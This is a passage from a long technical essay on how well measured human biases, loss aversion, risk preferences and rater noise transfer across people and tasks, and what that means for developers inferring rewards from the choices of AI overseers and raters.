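| Experience | Without AI | With false alarms from AI |
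|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 |
| Moderate | 18 | 14 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 |

The very experienced readers apparently ignored the false alarms, though 30 ratings are too few to rule out a modest effect. Because every reader also judged the scans without AI, this comparison isolates the effect of bad advice better than the mammogram figures, which compare wrong suggestions with right ones. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* uses a similar design, with ten trainee radiologists reading mammograms first without AI output and then with it. Its comparison of more and less experienced trainees is exploratory because each group had only five people.

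In both experiments with three levels of experience, inexperienced readers followed bad AI suggestions more than very experienced ones did, but the results differ on how much bias remained in the experts. Thomas Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output, explaining how the system reasons and making users feel accountable could all reduce automation bias. If he is right, a value of c estimated with one tool will not fit another that presents its suggestions differently, even when the same radiologists use both.

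### Feedback and the limits of a trained task

One of two possible explanations for this mixed record is that experience corrects a bias when people learn quickly and clearly how their decisions turned out. This fits card traders, who usually see what they gained from a trade, and judges, who rarely get comparable feedback because nobody can tell them afterwards what the correct sentence would have been.

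The futures traders are hard to reconcile with the idea that fast feedback reduces bias. Hardly anyone gets faster feedback than a trader on an exchange floor, and those in the experiment were involved in an average of about 537 contracts a day, yet they reacted more strongly than students to seeing every result. This may be partly because results are poor feedback on decisions. The bet in the experiment was favourable but lost two times out of three, so frequent results mostly showed people losses from a good choice. Engelmann and Hollard's study suggests that people also have to try the choice they would otherwise avoid. In its voluntary sessions, participants who had traded two or three times were no more willing to swap afterwards than those who had never traded, although each of these groups had only ten people.

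The other explanation is that expertise protects people from bias only in the task they trained for. It fits the radiologists, who were reading the images they read at work, and perhaps the futures traders, whose market knowledge was useless in an artificial lottery. It does not fit the judges, because sentencing is their job. It also does not easily fit the card traders, who swapped mugs and chocolate bars as if they had no endowment effect. Engelmann and Hollard in effect reply that these traders had learned how to trade, and that cards were just what they practised on. But if we define the trained task only after seeing the results, the explanation can fit almost any result.

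Expertise may protect people to the extent that it gives them a precise answer of their own to compare with the suggestion. The very experienced radiologists seem to have had one for most images. The judges lacked one, since Englich reports that experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file chose anything from acquittal to fifteen months in prison. A random number therefore had plenty of room to influence them. This would also explain why moderately experienced radiologists copied the AI almost as often as novices did, since their independent accuracy was probably not much better. None of these experiments directly varied the precision of experts' own answers, so this remains a conjecture.

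The explanations make different predictions about experts who review AI work outside their expertise. Suppose a radiologist who has read mammograms for twenty years has to check an AI's reports on brain scans. If expertise protects only within the trained task, the radiologist will behave like a novice, and a developer who needs a starting value for c should use the 60% found for inexperienced readers instead of the 37% found for very experienced ones. The same applies to a database engineer who has to approve AI-written cryptographic code.

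If feedback is what matters, not learning the right answers hinders reviewers more than an unfamiliar subject does. A reviewer who approves a wrong report and never hears about it learns nothing, like a reluctant trader who never trades. A developer could then reduce the bias by mixing in reports with known errors, requiring reviewers to check each one fully, and giving them the answer immediately. Reviewers should improve even in a field they did not train in, and some of the improvement should carry over to the next field, as it did from cards to chocolate. If they improve only on the types of error they have practised, that would support the trained-task explanation.

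On either account, a reviewer's seniority is a poor guide to how much weight their judgement deserves outside their field. Confidence may be no better a guide, because the experienced judges were more confident than the junior lawyers in their sentencing decisions, which were just as biased.

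## Measuring one person's risk attitude: the Basel-Berlin Risk Study

A developer who cannot rely on published averages or an overseer's seniority could measure the overseer directly, by having them choose between a few dozen gambles and fitting λ to the choices. The fitted value is useful only if it holds for the overseer across days and tasks. It should be about the same when the overseer is retested some weeks later, and consistent with the results of other tasks meant to measure the same attitude.

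*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) describes the Basel-Berlin Risk Study, in which 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day at a study centre in Basel or Berlin and completed 39 measures of risk taking. In 22 of these, people described their own attitudes to risk. Another eight covered how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them for real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Six months later, 109 participants repeated all the measures.

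| Type of measure | Average correlation between measures of this type | Average retest correlation after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported attitudes | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Self-reported risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The correlation between tasks was 0.08, so a person's result in one task explains less than 1% of the variation in another. When Frey and colleagues averaged each person's rank across the tasks, the averages looked almost like those of random ranks. The tasks also correlated only weakly with self-reported attitudes (0.06). By contrast, the two kinds of self-report shared a general factor, which had a retest correlation of 0.85 but explained almost none of the variation in the tasks. According to the University of Basel, a later paper on the same data by Andreas Pedroni and colleagues covers only the behavioural tasks. Economists now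 call the disagreement between such tasks the risk elicitation puzzle.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which pooled 358 measures from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The attitude measures correlated with each other at 0.41 on average, and the tasks at 0.20.

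This is a problem for a developer who needs a value for λ. Self-reports describe people more consistently, but there is no accepted formula for converting a self-rating of 7 out of 10 for risk-taking into a λ. Developers can estimate λ from choices between gambles, but a different task might have ranked the same overseer quite differently.

### The reliability paradox

One might expect the best-established biases to be the easiest to measure in individuals. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed why the opposite is often true. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. Every laboratory that repeated this experiment in a large replication project found the effect. Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-known tasks of this kind twice, three weeks apart, and calculated

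reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance).

The Stroop effect had a reliability of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. The flanker effect, in which surrounding arrows slow people's responses to a central arrow, had reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.57. People also respond faster to a large letter than to the small letters that form it. This effect was about the same size in both sessions, but its reliability was zero.

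Experimenters like effects that are nearly the same in everyone, because the average is then precise and easy to replicate. But if people hardly differ, the numerator in the formula is small, and even a little noise will change their ranking. In the first group, the flanker effect had a measurement error of only 15 milliseconds. Its reliability of 0.40 implies that the standard deviation of people's true effects may have been no more than about 12 milliseconds.

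Measuring an effect as the difference between two conditions lowers reliability further, because subtraction removes whatever is stable about a person in both, such as general speed, and keeps the noise from each. In Hedge and colleagues' flanker task, reaction times in the two conditions had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66 before subtraction. Anchoring has the same problem, since measuring it means comparing answers after high and low anchors, and nobody can answer the same question twice as if it were new.

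Low reliability does not always rule out a correction. If every reviewer gave an AI's figure a weight between 0.28 and 0.32, a retest would rank them inconsistently, but a developer could use 0.30 for everyone and be nearly right. So a developer needs to know both how reliable the measure is and how much people differ. People seem to differ a lot in loss aversion. In *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion*, the fitted λ of 55 people ranged from 0.60 to 7.14, with a mean of 1.92 and a standard deviation of 1.31. Some of that range is noise, but a single value is unlikely to suit everyone.

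### How much of the problem is noise

Some researchers attribute inconsistent estimates of λ more to poor estimation than to inconsistency in people themselves. Fitting λ to one person's choices alone can produce extreme values when there are few choices. A hierarchical model assumes that everyone's λ comes from a common distribution. It estimates the distribution's mean and spread together with each person's λ, and pulls each person's estimate towards the mean, most strongly when that person's data are weakest.

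*Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023) fitted such models to the choices of 49 people who did the same gambling task twice, two weeks apart. The task used 90 choices to find each person's indifference point, then offered 120 gambles close to it, where choices are most informative. The reliability of λ was 0.68 when each session was modelled separately, and 0.87 when a single model covered both sessions and estimated the correlation between them. Earlier studies had found reliabilities between about 0.25 and 0.61.

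The 0.87 describes how stable people's underlying λ was after the model had allowed for noise. A developer who has one session from one overseer still has a noisy estimate, so 0.68 is the better guide. Even so, parameters from the first session predicted 68% of the same person's later choices, compared with 50% for guessing, and did significantly better than the group's average parameters. Average λ fell slightly between the sessions, so a single measurement may also go out of date.

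Better methods can improve reliability on other tasks too. *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life* reports that modelling two sessions jointly raised the reliability of an inhibition task from 0.51 to 0.70. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned Stroop-type and flanker-type tasks that gave reliable individual estimates in under 100 trials, whereas Hedge and colleagues used 720 per task.

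All of these gains concern the same task on two occasions. Noise also weakens the correlation between different tasks, and a standard correction divides that correlation by the tasks' reliability. For the behavioural tasks in Basel and Berlin, dividing the average correlation of 0.08 by the average reliability of 0.46 gives about 0.17. This rough calculation suggests that the tasks would agree weakly even if they contained no noise. Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation individually and still found a clear gap between tasks and self-reports. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

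*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) provides the best evidence on the other side. It studied attitudes to gambles whose odds are vague or in dispute. One method asked what sure sum people would accept in exchange for such a gamble, and another asked what gamble with known odds they would accept. The correlation between the two methods was 0.05 to 0.17 with one question per method, and 0.36 to 0.67 in a later experiment that averaged seven questions per method. So noise had hidden a good deal of agreement between these two methods.

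Averaging helped much less with their remaining method, a plain choice between two options, which is the closest to what a rater of AI answers does. Its retest correlation was 0.26 with one question and 0.31 to 0.33 with seven. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) also suggests that noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement between methods. It models noise explicitly and still finds differences between the risk aversion in people's choices and in the values they put on the same lotteries. Choices implied more risk aversion than valuations in one family of problems, less in another, and almost the same in a third. The layout of a task probably matters as well. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) attributes differences between behavioural tasks to how each arranges its options.

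Even a precise estimate can mislead when the stakes change. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) gives the example of Anne, whom a standard model rates as more risk-averse and less noisy than Bob. When the stakes triple, the same model predicts that she will take more risks than he does. Tripling every outcome multiplies the difference in value between two options by 3^ρ, where ρ is the curvature exponent. Suppose ρ is 0.2 for Anne and 0.6 for Bob, which gives multipliers of 1.25 and 1.93. If Anne picks a safe option 73% of the time and Bob picks it 69% of the time, the Boltzmann model predicts 78% for Anne and 82% for Bob at triple the stakes. A developer who uses small sums to rank overseers by caution can therefore get the order wrong for large ones.

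### What AI advisers do with one noisy answer

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used the Basel-Berlin data to test what happens when an AI system treats a single self-rating as accurate. In the data, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks on a scale from 0 to 10, then did so again six months later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of people changed their rating by two points or more. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven language models each person's profile twice, changing only the rating, and asked what share of the person's savings to put in stocks. The recommended share for the same person differed by an average of 11 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model.

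Some people may really have changed their minds in six months. If all of the change is noise, and nothing else in the profile predicts the attitude, the best simple estimate is

attitude = group average + reliability × (answer − group average).

If the group average is 3 and the reliability is 0.57, adjusting for reliability changes an answer of 8 to 5.9. This reduces the error across a group, but it gives too low a score to a person who really is an 8. A similar problem arose when Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that risk answers are unreliable. In profiles of American households, the warning raised the share of stocks the models recommended from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused any risk.

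Asking the client again worked better. In a scripted test, a client gave an answer one level away from an earlier one. When the models advised immediately, the new answer changed the share of stocks by 33.5 points. The change was only 1.9 points when the models first received the client's reply to a clarifying question, saying that the new answer was a mistake. When the client confirmed the new answer, the models still followed it. Real clients will often be less clear than the script, but a developer can ask the same question of a rater whose judgements conflict.

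### Combining a published mean with an overseer's own choices

A developer with a few measurements from an overseer need not choose between them and the literature. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* gives the formula for combining them:

combined λ = (1 − ω) × own estimate + ω × published mean, with ω = s² / (s² + τ²).

Here s is the standard error of the overseer's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of true values around the published mean. The published mean gets more weight when the overseer's data are noisier.

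Suppose an overseer's choices give a λ of 1.30 with a standard error of 0.20. The published mean is 1.955, and the averages from individual papers vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.743. The weight on the published mean, ω, is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.552), or about 0.07, and the combined estimate is 1.34. The literature shifts the estimate by 0.04 and adds about as much information as 7% more data from the overseer would.

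Using the standard error of the published mean, 0.07, as τ is a serious mistake that is easy to make, because that figure measures only how precisely researchers know the average. It makes ω 0.89 and the combined estimate 1.88, so the overseer's own choices hardly count. For the rater who was indifferent between the two answers about booking software, an AI that used 1.88 would risk losing up to 113 hours for an even chance of saving 100, while an AI that used 1.34 would risk at most 81.

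Two numbers in this example are too favourable. The τ of 0.743 covers differences between papers but not between individuals, and few overseers' estimates will have a standard error as small as 0.20. If the 55 people whose fitted λ had a standard deviation of 1.31 were measured with a reliability of 0.68, the typical standard error would be 0.74 and the true differences between them would have a standard deviation of 1.08. Adding the variance between papers to the variance between people gives a τ of 1.31, which matches the standard deviation of the fitted λ only by coincidence.

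| Value used for τ | Combined λ if the standard error is 0.20 | Combined λ if the standard error is 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (precision of the published mean, a mistake) | 1.88 | 1.95 |
| 0.743 (differences between papers) | 1.34 | 1.63 |
| 1.31 (differences between papers and between people) | 1.31 | 1.46 |

The 0.74 is probably too high for someone with a λ near 1.30, because standard errors in the meta-analysis grew with λ. The formula also assumes a symmetric distribution, but published values have a long upper tail. Repeating the first calculation with logarithms gives 1.37 instead of 1.34, which is a small change compared with the differences in the table.

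Four times as many choices would halve the standard error if the errors were independent, but choices from one session share that day's mood and attention. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* suggests that stable estimates may require more than one session. A developer with twenty raters on the same task can also fit a hierarchical model, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the group's average instead of 1.955. Differences between papers then have little effect on the estimates, because all the raters face the same task, and the published mean matters mainly for the first few raters.

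## Models of risky choice carried to new people and new gambles

An AI that learns from overseers uses a whole model of human choice, which combines curvature, decision weights, λ and β. An error in one of these parameters can offset an error in another, so a model may predict choices well even if its individual parameters are unstable. Researchers have tested this by fitting models to one group's choices and using them to predict another group's. The models they tested include prospect theory, machine-learning methods that assume no theory of choice, and a language model trained on the records of psychology experiments.

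### Borrowed parameters in 44 pools of participants

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) used data on 44 pools of participants from 14 papers. Twelve of the papers supply one pool each, one supplies two, and a worldwide study of risk attitudes supplies 30, each from a different country. Each pool contains between 72 and 8,906 answers. Every answer is a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person considers as good as a given lottery with two possible prizes. Someone who would be equally happy with $3 or an even chance of $10 has a certainty equivalent of $3.

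Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one pool and used it to predict the answers in another. They define three measures of success:

- Transfer error is the typical size of the model's mistakes in the new pool, here in dollars.
- Normalised transfer error is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the compared methods achieves when fitted to the new pool itself.
- Transfer deterioration is the transfer error divided by the error of the same model when refitted to the new pool.

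Suppose prospect theory, with parameters estimated from a Swiss pool, misses Peruvian answers by $6. Refitted to the Peruvian pool, it misses by $5, and the best method fitted there misses by $4. The transfer error is $6, the normalised error is 1.5 ($6/$4) and the deterioration is 1.2 ($6/$5). No method has zero error, because people give different answers to the same lottery. Deterioration is the most useful measure for a developer considering borrowed parameters, since it shows how much accuracy is lost by not collecting new data. However, a low value does not prove that a model is good, because a model that is equally bad everywhere also has low deterioration.

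The comparison included expected utility theory, several versions of prospect theory and two machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions about their prizes and odds, then predicts the average answer in the group. Kernel regression predicts from the answers to similar lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the methods within the same pool, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. Prospect theory's average error was only 1.06 times the forest's, while expected utility theory's was 1.21 times.

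The order reversed between pools. The table gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile across all 1,892 ways of choosing one pool to fit and another to predict.

| Method | Transfer error | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (one parameter) | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory (four parameters) | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
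| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends of the ranges are nearly identical, so the choice of method matters little in a favorable pairing, but the upper ends differ. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairings, though rarely by much, and in the worst pairing its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's. The ranges cover 90% of the observed pairings, but the guaranteed coverage for a new pool is only 81%, because nobody has yet observed how that pool behaves.

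Prospect theory fits better than expected utility within pools, but its upper limits for normalised error and deterioration are higher. Its additional parameters improve the fit when a researcher can estimate them from the same pool, but some of that benefit is lost when they come from elsewhere. At the 95th percentile, prospect theory's error was 82% larger with borrowed parameters than with refitted ones.

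The version of prospect theory in this test has one exponent for gains, one for losses, and two parameters for decision weights, but no λ. The experiment therefore tests whether curvature and probability weighting transfer, and doesn't show whether a borrowed λ would do better or worse. The weighting formula also differs from Tversky and Kahneman's. With γ at 0.61 and the second parameter at 1, it gives an even chance a weight of 0.50, while theirs gives 0.42, so an estimate of γ, like one of λ, has to be used with the formula it came from.

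The 81% guarantee depends on the new pool being a random draw from the same population of pools. A pool of people who judge AI answers is not such a draw, and researchers may have chosen to run their experiments where they expected clear results. When Andrews and colleagues compared each method's worst case on a new pool from a different population, prospect theory still did better than the forest. This supports the ranking of the methods, but the ranges in the table may be too narrow for AI overseers.

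### New people and new gambles are different problems

When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 30 country samples, the transfer errors of the theories and the machine-learning methods became indistinguishable. Participants in 29 of these countries had valued the same 27 lotteries, and those in the other had valued 23 of them. The forest was as flexible as before and still had to predict the answers of new groups of people, but the lotteries were no longer unlike those it had learned from. This suggests that its earlier failures came from unfamiliar lotteries, rather than from being flexible enough to learn the quirks of one group.

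In the paper's example, a lottery pays $10 or nothing with equal probability, and people in one pool value it at $3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this answer exactly. If people in a second pool value the same lottery at $4, both methods predict $3 and miss by $1. People in a third pool face a new lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and otherwise $10, and they value it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts a little under $11, because its formula relates the value of one lottery to the value of another. The tree has no such formula, so it predicts $3 again and misses by $8.

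The full data show the same pattern. In three pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. When the forest learned from one of these, its error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times when it learned from any other pool. The gap also narrowed when the methods learned from three pools at once, which gave the forest a wider range of lotteries.

So a formula helps mainly with new questions, not with new people, whose different attitudes hurt every method equally. A developer who gives the same comparisons to a new team of raters gains little from prospect theory and needs some data from that team. There is more reason to use a formula when the same raters move from booking software to medical advice, provided it is the right formula.

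For simple lotteries it seems to be nearly right. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness, which compares a model with a naive rule, such as taking each lottery at its average payout, and with the best possible prediction:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

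If the error is 100 for the naive rule, 60 for the best possible prediction and 62 for the model, completeness is 95%. Several papers that Liang reviews found that economic models are nearly complete for lotteries with two or three outcomes. In those cases, a better formula cannot help much, and better predictions must come from information the formula leaves out, such as the wording of the question or the person answering it. Liang adds that machine learning might still find more patterns in larger datasets.

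### Thirteen thousand gambles online

The largest such dataset grew out of the choice prediction competitions of 2015 and 2018, in which researchers tried to predict how people would choose between gambles. The 2015 data come from laboratories at two Israeli universities, where 446 participants each faced 30 of 150 problems and made 25 choices on each. BEAST, a successful model in these contests, adds the results of four kinds of mental simulation to a gamble's expected value.

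In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used the same format online. Their dataset, choices13k, contains over 13,000 problems, of which they analysed 9,831. They recruited its 14,711 participants through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. With that much data, they could use neural networks to search for the best version of each theory. To represent expected utility theory, for example, they let a network fit any curve relating money to value, but required it to combine the values as the theory prescribes. They then relaxed the restrictions step by step.

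| What the network could learn | Problems on which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| A value curve (expected utility) | 81.4% |
| A value curve and decision weights (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| A mixture of two value curves and two weighting functions | 84.2% |
| Anything, including effects of one gamble on the value of the other | 84.8% |

These results largely support the classic theories. The learned value curve resembled those that economists had drawn by hand, with each further dollar mattering less and losses treated differently from gains. None of 21 other theories predicted better than prospect theory. The learned weighting function overweighted small and medium probabilities, but much less than published applications of prospect theory usually suggest. Peterson and colleagues attribute this difference partly to their wider range of problems. A developer who used a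 γ from the older literature would have overcorrected for these participants.

The mixture in the third row matters most for loss aversion. It has one value curve that treats gains and losses symmetrically and another that is loss averse, and a small network sets the weight on each curve for a given pair of gambles. The best predictors of these weights were the largest outcome, the smallest outcome and how much the outcomes varied. On this account, a person's λ varies from problem to problem. A single λ fitted to all the problems would average over the two curves, and might describe neither the problems on which people are loss averse nor those on which they aren't. This fits the finding that λ depends on the stakes and on the range of gains and losses, although the two results come from quite different kinds of analysis.

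The theories predicted better than the networks when there were as few problems as in earlier experiments, and the networks overtook them only as the data grew. A developer with a few hundred comparisons from a team of raters is working with a similarly small dataset.

### How much of the difference is noise

Peterson and colleagues confirmed their main results with 1,000 new problems and new participants, but they again recruited the participants online. In 2024, another team tested whether networks trained on online choices could predict laboratory choices, and vice versa. They first trained a network on artificial choices generated by BEAST, because the 150 problems in the 2015 competition data were too few for a network to learn from, and then trained it on the competition data. The network predicted the share of people who would pick each gamble. Its mean squared error, multiplied by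 100, was 0.53 on laboratory problems that it had not been trained on and 2.77 on the online test problems. These correspond to typical errors of about 7 and 17 percentage points.

Every method the team tried, not only this network, did much better on the type of data it was trained on, a pattern known as dataset bias. Networks trained on the huge online dataset also did poorly on the small laboratory one, so more data did not fix the problem.

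To find the cause, the team compared the predictions of a network trained on laboratory data with those of a network trained on online data for the same problems. The predictions differed most when one gamble was clearly better than the other. The clearest cases involve stochastic dominance, where one gamble offers at least as good a chance as the other of reaching any given amount, and a better chance of reaching some amounts. In the laboratory, people chose the dominant gamble between 84% and 100% of the time on nearly all such problems. Online, they chose it between 62% and 97% of the time. No plausible value of λ or γ explains why someone would choose the dominated gamble, so the team suspected noise.

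Their noise model has two parts. A proportion g of the online participants guess, and the rest choose as laboratory participants would, but less consistently:

share choosing A = g × ½ + (1 − g) × logistic(f × L)

Here L is the log-odds of choosing A according to the laboratory network, and f is a number below 1 that pulls the odds towards even. The estimates were 0.276 for g and 0.624 for f. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose A, the noise model lowers this to 76%. It lowers a prediction of 100% to 86%.

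This correction reduced the error on the online training problems from 2.69 to 1.49, which closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory-trained network and one trained on the online data. The team estimated the correction's two numbers from the online choices, so the result shows that noise can account for much of the difference, but not that the difference could have been predicted from laboratory data. The rest may have many causes, since the laboratory participants were Israeli students and the online participants were American workers, the pay was different, and the laboratory participants repeated each problem more often. The laboratory is not necessarily the better standard, because participants there also fail tests of whether they have read the instructions.

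In the Boltzmann model, L is β times the difference in reward between two options, so multiplying L by 0.624 is the same as multiplying β by 0.624. No single value of β can reproduce the effect of some raters guessing. Suppose 27.6% of a team of raters guess without reading the answers and the others have a β of 0.1 per hour. For a software change worth 20 hours, 78% of the team will choose the right answer, and for one worth 60 hours, 86% will. A program that doesn't account for guessing would infer a β of 0.062 from the first comparison and 0.030 from the second. The raters would seem to become less careful as more is at stake, even though the same share of them guesses in both comparisons.

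Many people who rate AI answers work online and are paid by the task, like the participants in choices13k. A β estimated from students in a laboratory is therefore a particularly poor choice for modeling these raters, even if the students weigh gains and losses exactly as the raters do.

### A good fit when nobody sees the odds

All of these experiments showed participants a lottery, with its prizes and usually its odds. Oversight often involves several separate risks instead of a single lottery. A reviewer with time to check only one of two software modules may have an idea of how likely each is to fail, but nobody has worked out the probability that neither, one or both will.

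*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) studied such a choice with 2,640 people. Participants played a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers. Each customer had some probability of buying, the promotion raised it, and the participant's earnings depended on the total number of sales. Half of the participants saw only these probabilities. The others also saw the probabilities of zero, one or two sales for each choice.

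Prospect theory predicted choices well when applied to those resulting odds. But Hong and colleagues consider it an implausible description of how participants who had not seen the odds made their choices, because those participants would have had to work out the odds and then distort them. A computer search for better formulas found some that use simpler quantities, mainly each customer's probability of buying after the promotion and the size of the increase. For participants who had seen the odds, one of these formulas worked well after Hong and colleagues added a prospect theory component.

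Displaying the odds also changed the choices. When both promotions raised the probability by the same amount, people tended to pick the customer who was already more likely to buy. The effect size of this preference was between 1.46 and 1.76 in the group that did not see the odds and between 0.73 and 0.77 in the group that did, although the underlying risks were the same for both.

A developer who fitted prospect theory to reviewers' choices about modules might therefore get good predictions even though the fitted γ described a calculation that the reviewers never made. If the developer then improved the review tool by displaying the overall risk, the reviewers would choose differently and the old γ would be wrong. Good predictions on one screen layout are weak evidence that the formula has transferred, and the test is whether it still predicts choices when the layout changes.

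### Centaur, a model without bias parameters

A developer could also train a language model to predict people's choices directly instead of using a formula. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur* by further training an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, Psych-101 contains over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, on subjects from risk-taking to moral dilemmas. Centaur reads an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far, and predicts the next choice.

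Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. The participants in this comparison were new, but the experiments were the ones in its training data, which makes the result similar to a test within one of Andrews and colleagues' pools. Binz and colleagues therefore added three harder tests:

- They changed the story. Psych-101 includes a task in which people choose spaceships that fly to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur had to predict choices in a version with magic carpets instead.
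- They changed the structure, giving Centaur an experiment with three options when the closest ones in its training data had two.
- They changed the domain to logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

Centaur predicted choices better than the original language model in all three tests. The random forest could not have attempted all three, because a forest trained on lotteries cannot take a logic puzzle as input. But all three tests were still psychology experiments, in which someone reads short instructions and picks from a few labelled options. Reading two long answers about booking software and judging which is better is a bigger departure from the training data than replacing a spaceship with a magic carpet.

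Most criticism of the published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), was about whether Centaur explains anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but disputes that the model brings psychologists closer to a unified theory of the mind. Sceptics also pointed out that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave reaction times that no human could match. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mechanism, and the same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs cannot show that a system works as people do, because a system with no cognition could produce the same outputs.

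One result in the published paper partly answers this. In a test using four economic games, Centaur predicted the moves of either human or artificial players. It was right 64% of the time about the humans and 35% of the time about the artificial players, and the people who had taken the original test also predicted humans better. So the finished model does not predict all behaviour equally well. The result does not address the objection that the same training could have produced a good model of the artificial players if the data had come from them.

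A developer may not care whether Centaur thinks like a person, as long as it predicts what raters will do. Its wrong predictions about digits and reaction times matter more to that developer. They suggest that Centaur can fail badly where no experiment in its training data constrained its behavior. Human limits of memory and speed are among the likeliest sources of error when a reviewer has a long document and little time.

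Even if Centaur could predict every choice, the main problem of reward inference would remain unsolved, since Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes an AI with that ability. Centaur could predict that a rater will reject the new booking software, but it has no λ that a developer could set to 1 to see what the rater would choose without the bias. A developer could run a simulated gambling experiment on Centaur and fit λ to its answers, but that would be an indirect way to get another estimate like the published ones, with the same doubts about whether it transfers.

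General-purpose language models are an alternative that needs no special training. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 of them predicted groups of people's answers to questions in 20 datasets, including choices13k. A score of 100 means perfectly predicting the share of people who gave each answer, and 0 means doing no better than assuming every answer is equally popular. The best model scored 40.8, most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. These models date from early 2025 or before, and scores rose steadily with model size, so current models may well do better.

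A second problem may be harder for later models to overcome. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people largely agreed but worsened them where people were divided. The models also had particular difficulty with specific demographic groups. A developer who used language models to estimate how much overseers differ from one another would be relying on them where Hu and colleagues found them weakest.

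One proposal for AI oversight, posted on an internet forum, would have a model trained on Psych-101 watch a debate between two AI systems and flag claims likely to mislead the human judge. The weights for each bias would come from the research literature, but the literature mostly reports effect sizes, not weights. The proposal was untested when it appeared, and its author doubted whether success in short experiments would carry over to free-form argument.

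### Borrowing some parameters and refitting others

Developers can borrow only part of a human model. Andrews and colleagues also define partial transfer, in which some parameters come from old pools and the rest from the new one, though they give no results for it. The evidence suggests keeping the form of prospect theory for simple gambles with stated odds, because it works for gambles that the original participants never saw. Curvature and decision weights can come from elsewhere if the developer accepts an error that may be up to 80% larger, but the noise has to be estimated from the raters themselves.

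Noise is also the easiest part to measure. The developer can mix in a few pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong, such as two cost estimates that are identical except for an addition error in one. Someone who guesses will pick the wrong answer half the time, so if 14% of the choices are wrong, about 28% of the raters are guessing. The developer can then estimate β from comparisons with a smaller but known difference in quality.

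Skipping this step would distort λ as well. When raters with a λ of 2.25 and a β of 0.1 compare the two answers about booking software, 15% choose the new software if nobody guesses. If 27.6% of them guess, the share rises to 25%, and a program that doesn't account for guessing would estimate λ at 2.04. For raters with a λ of 1.31, the same mistake gives an estimate of 1.42. Both estimates move towards 1.67, the value at which the two answers feel equally good. Two teams with quite different attitudes to loss would therefore look more alike than they are, and the developer might mistake this for evidence that λ transfers.

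None of these tests provides a value of λ that a model of AI overseers could use. Andrews and colleagues left λ out, Peterson and colleagues' best interpretable model switches between a loss-averse curve and a symmetric one, and Centaur does not contain it. If people do switch this way, a developer would need to know which features of an AI's answer make a rater use the loss-averse curve. In choices13k, the switch depended on the sizes of the best and worst outcomes, which an answer about software or medicine seldom states.

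## Simulated reward learning with right and wrong models of human error

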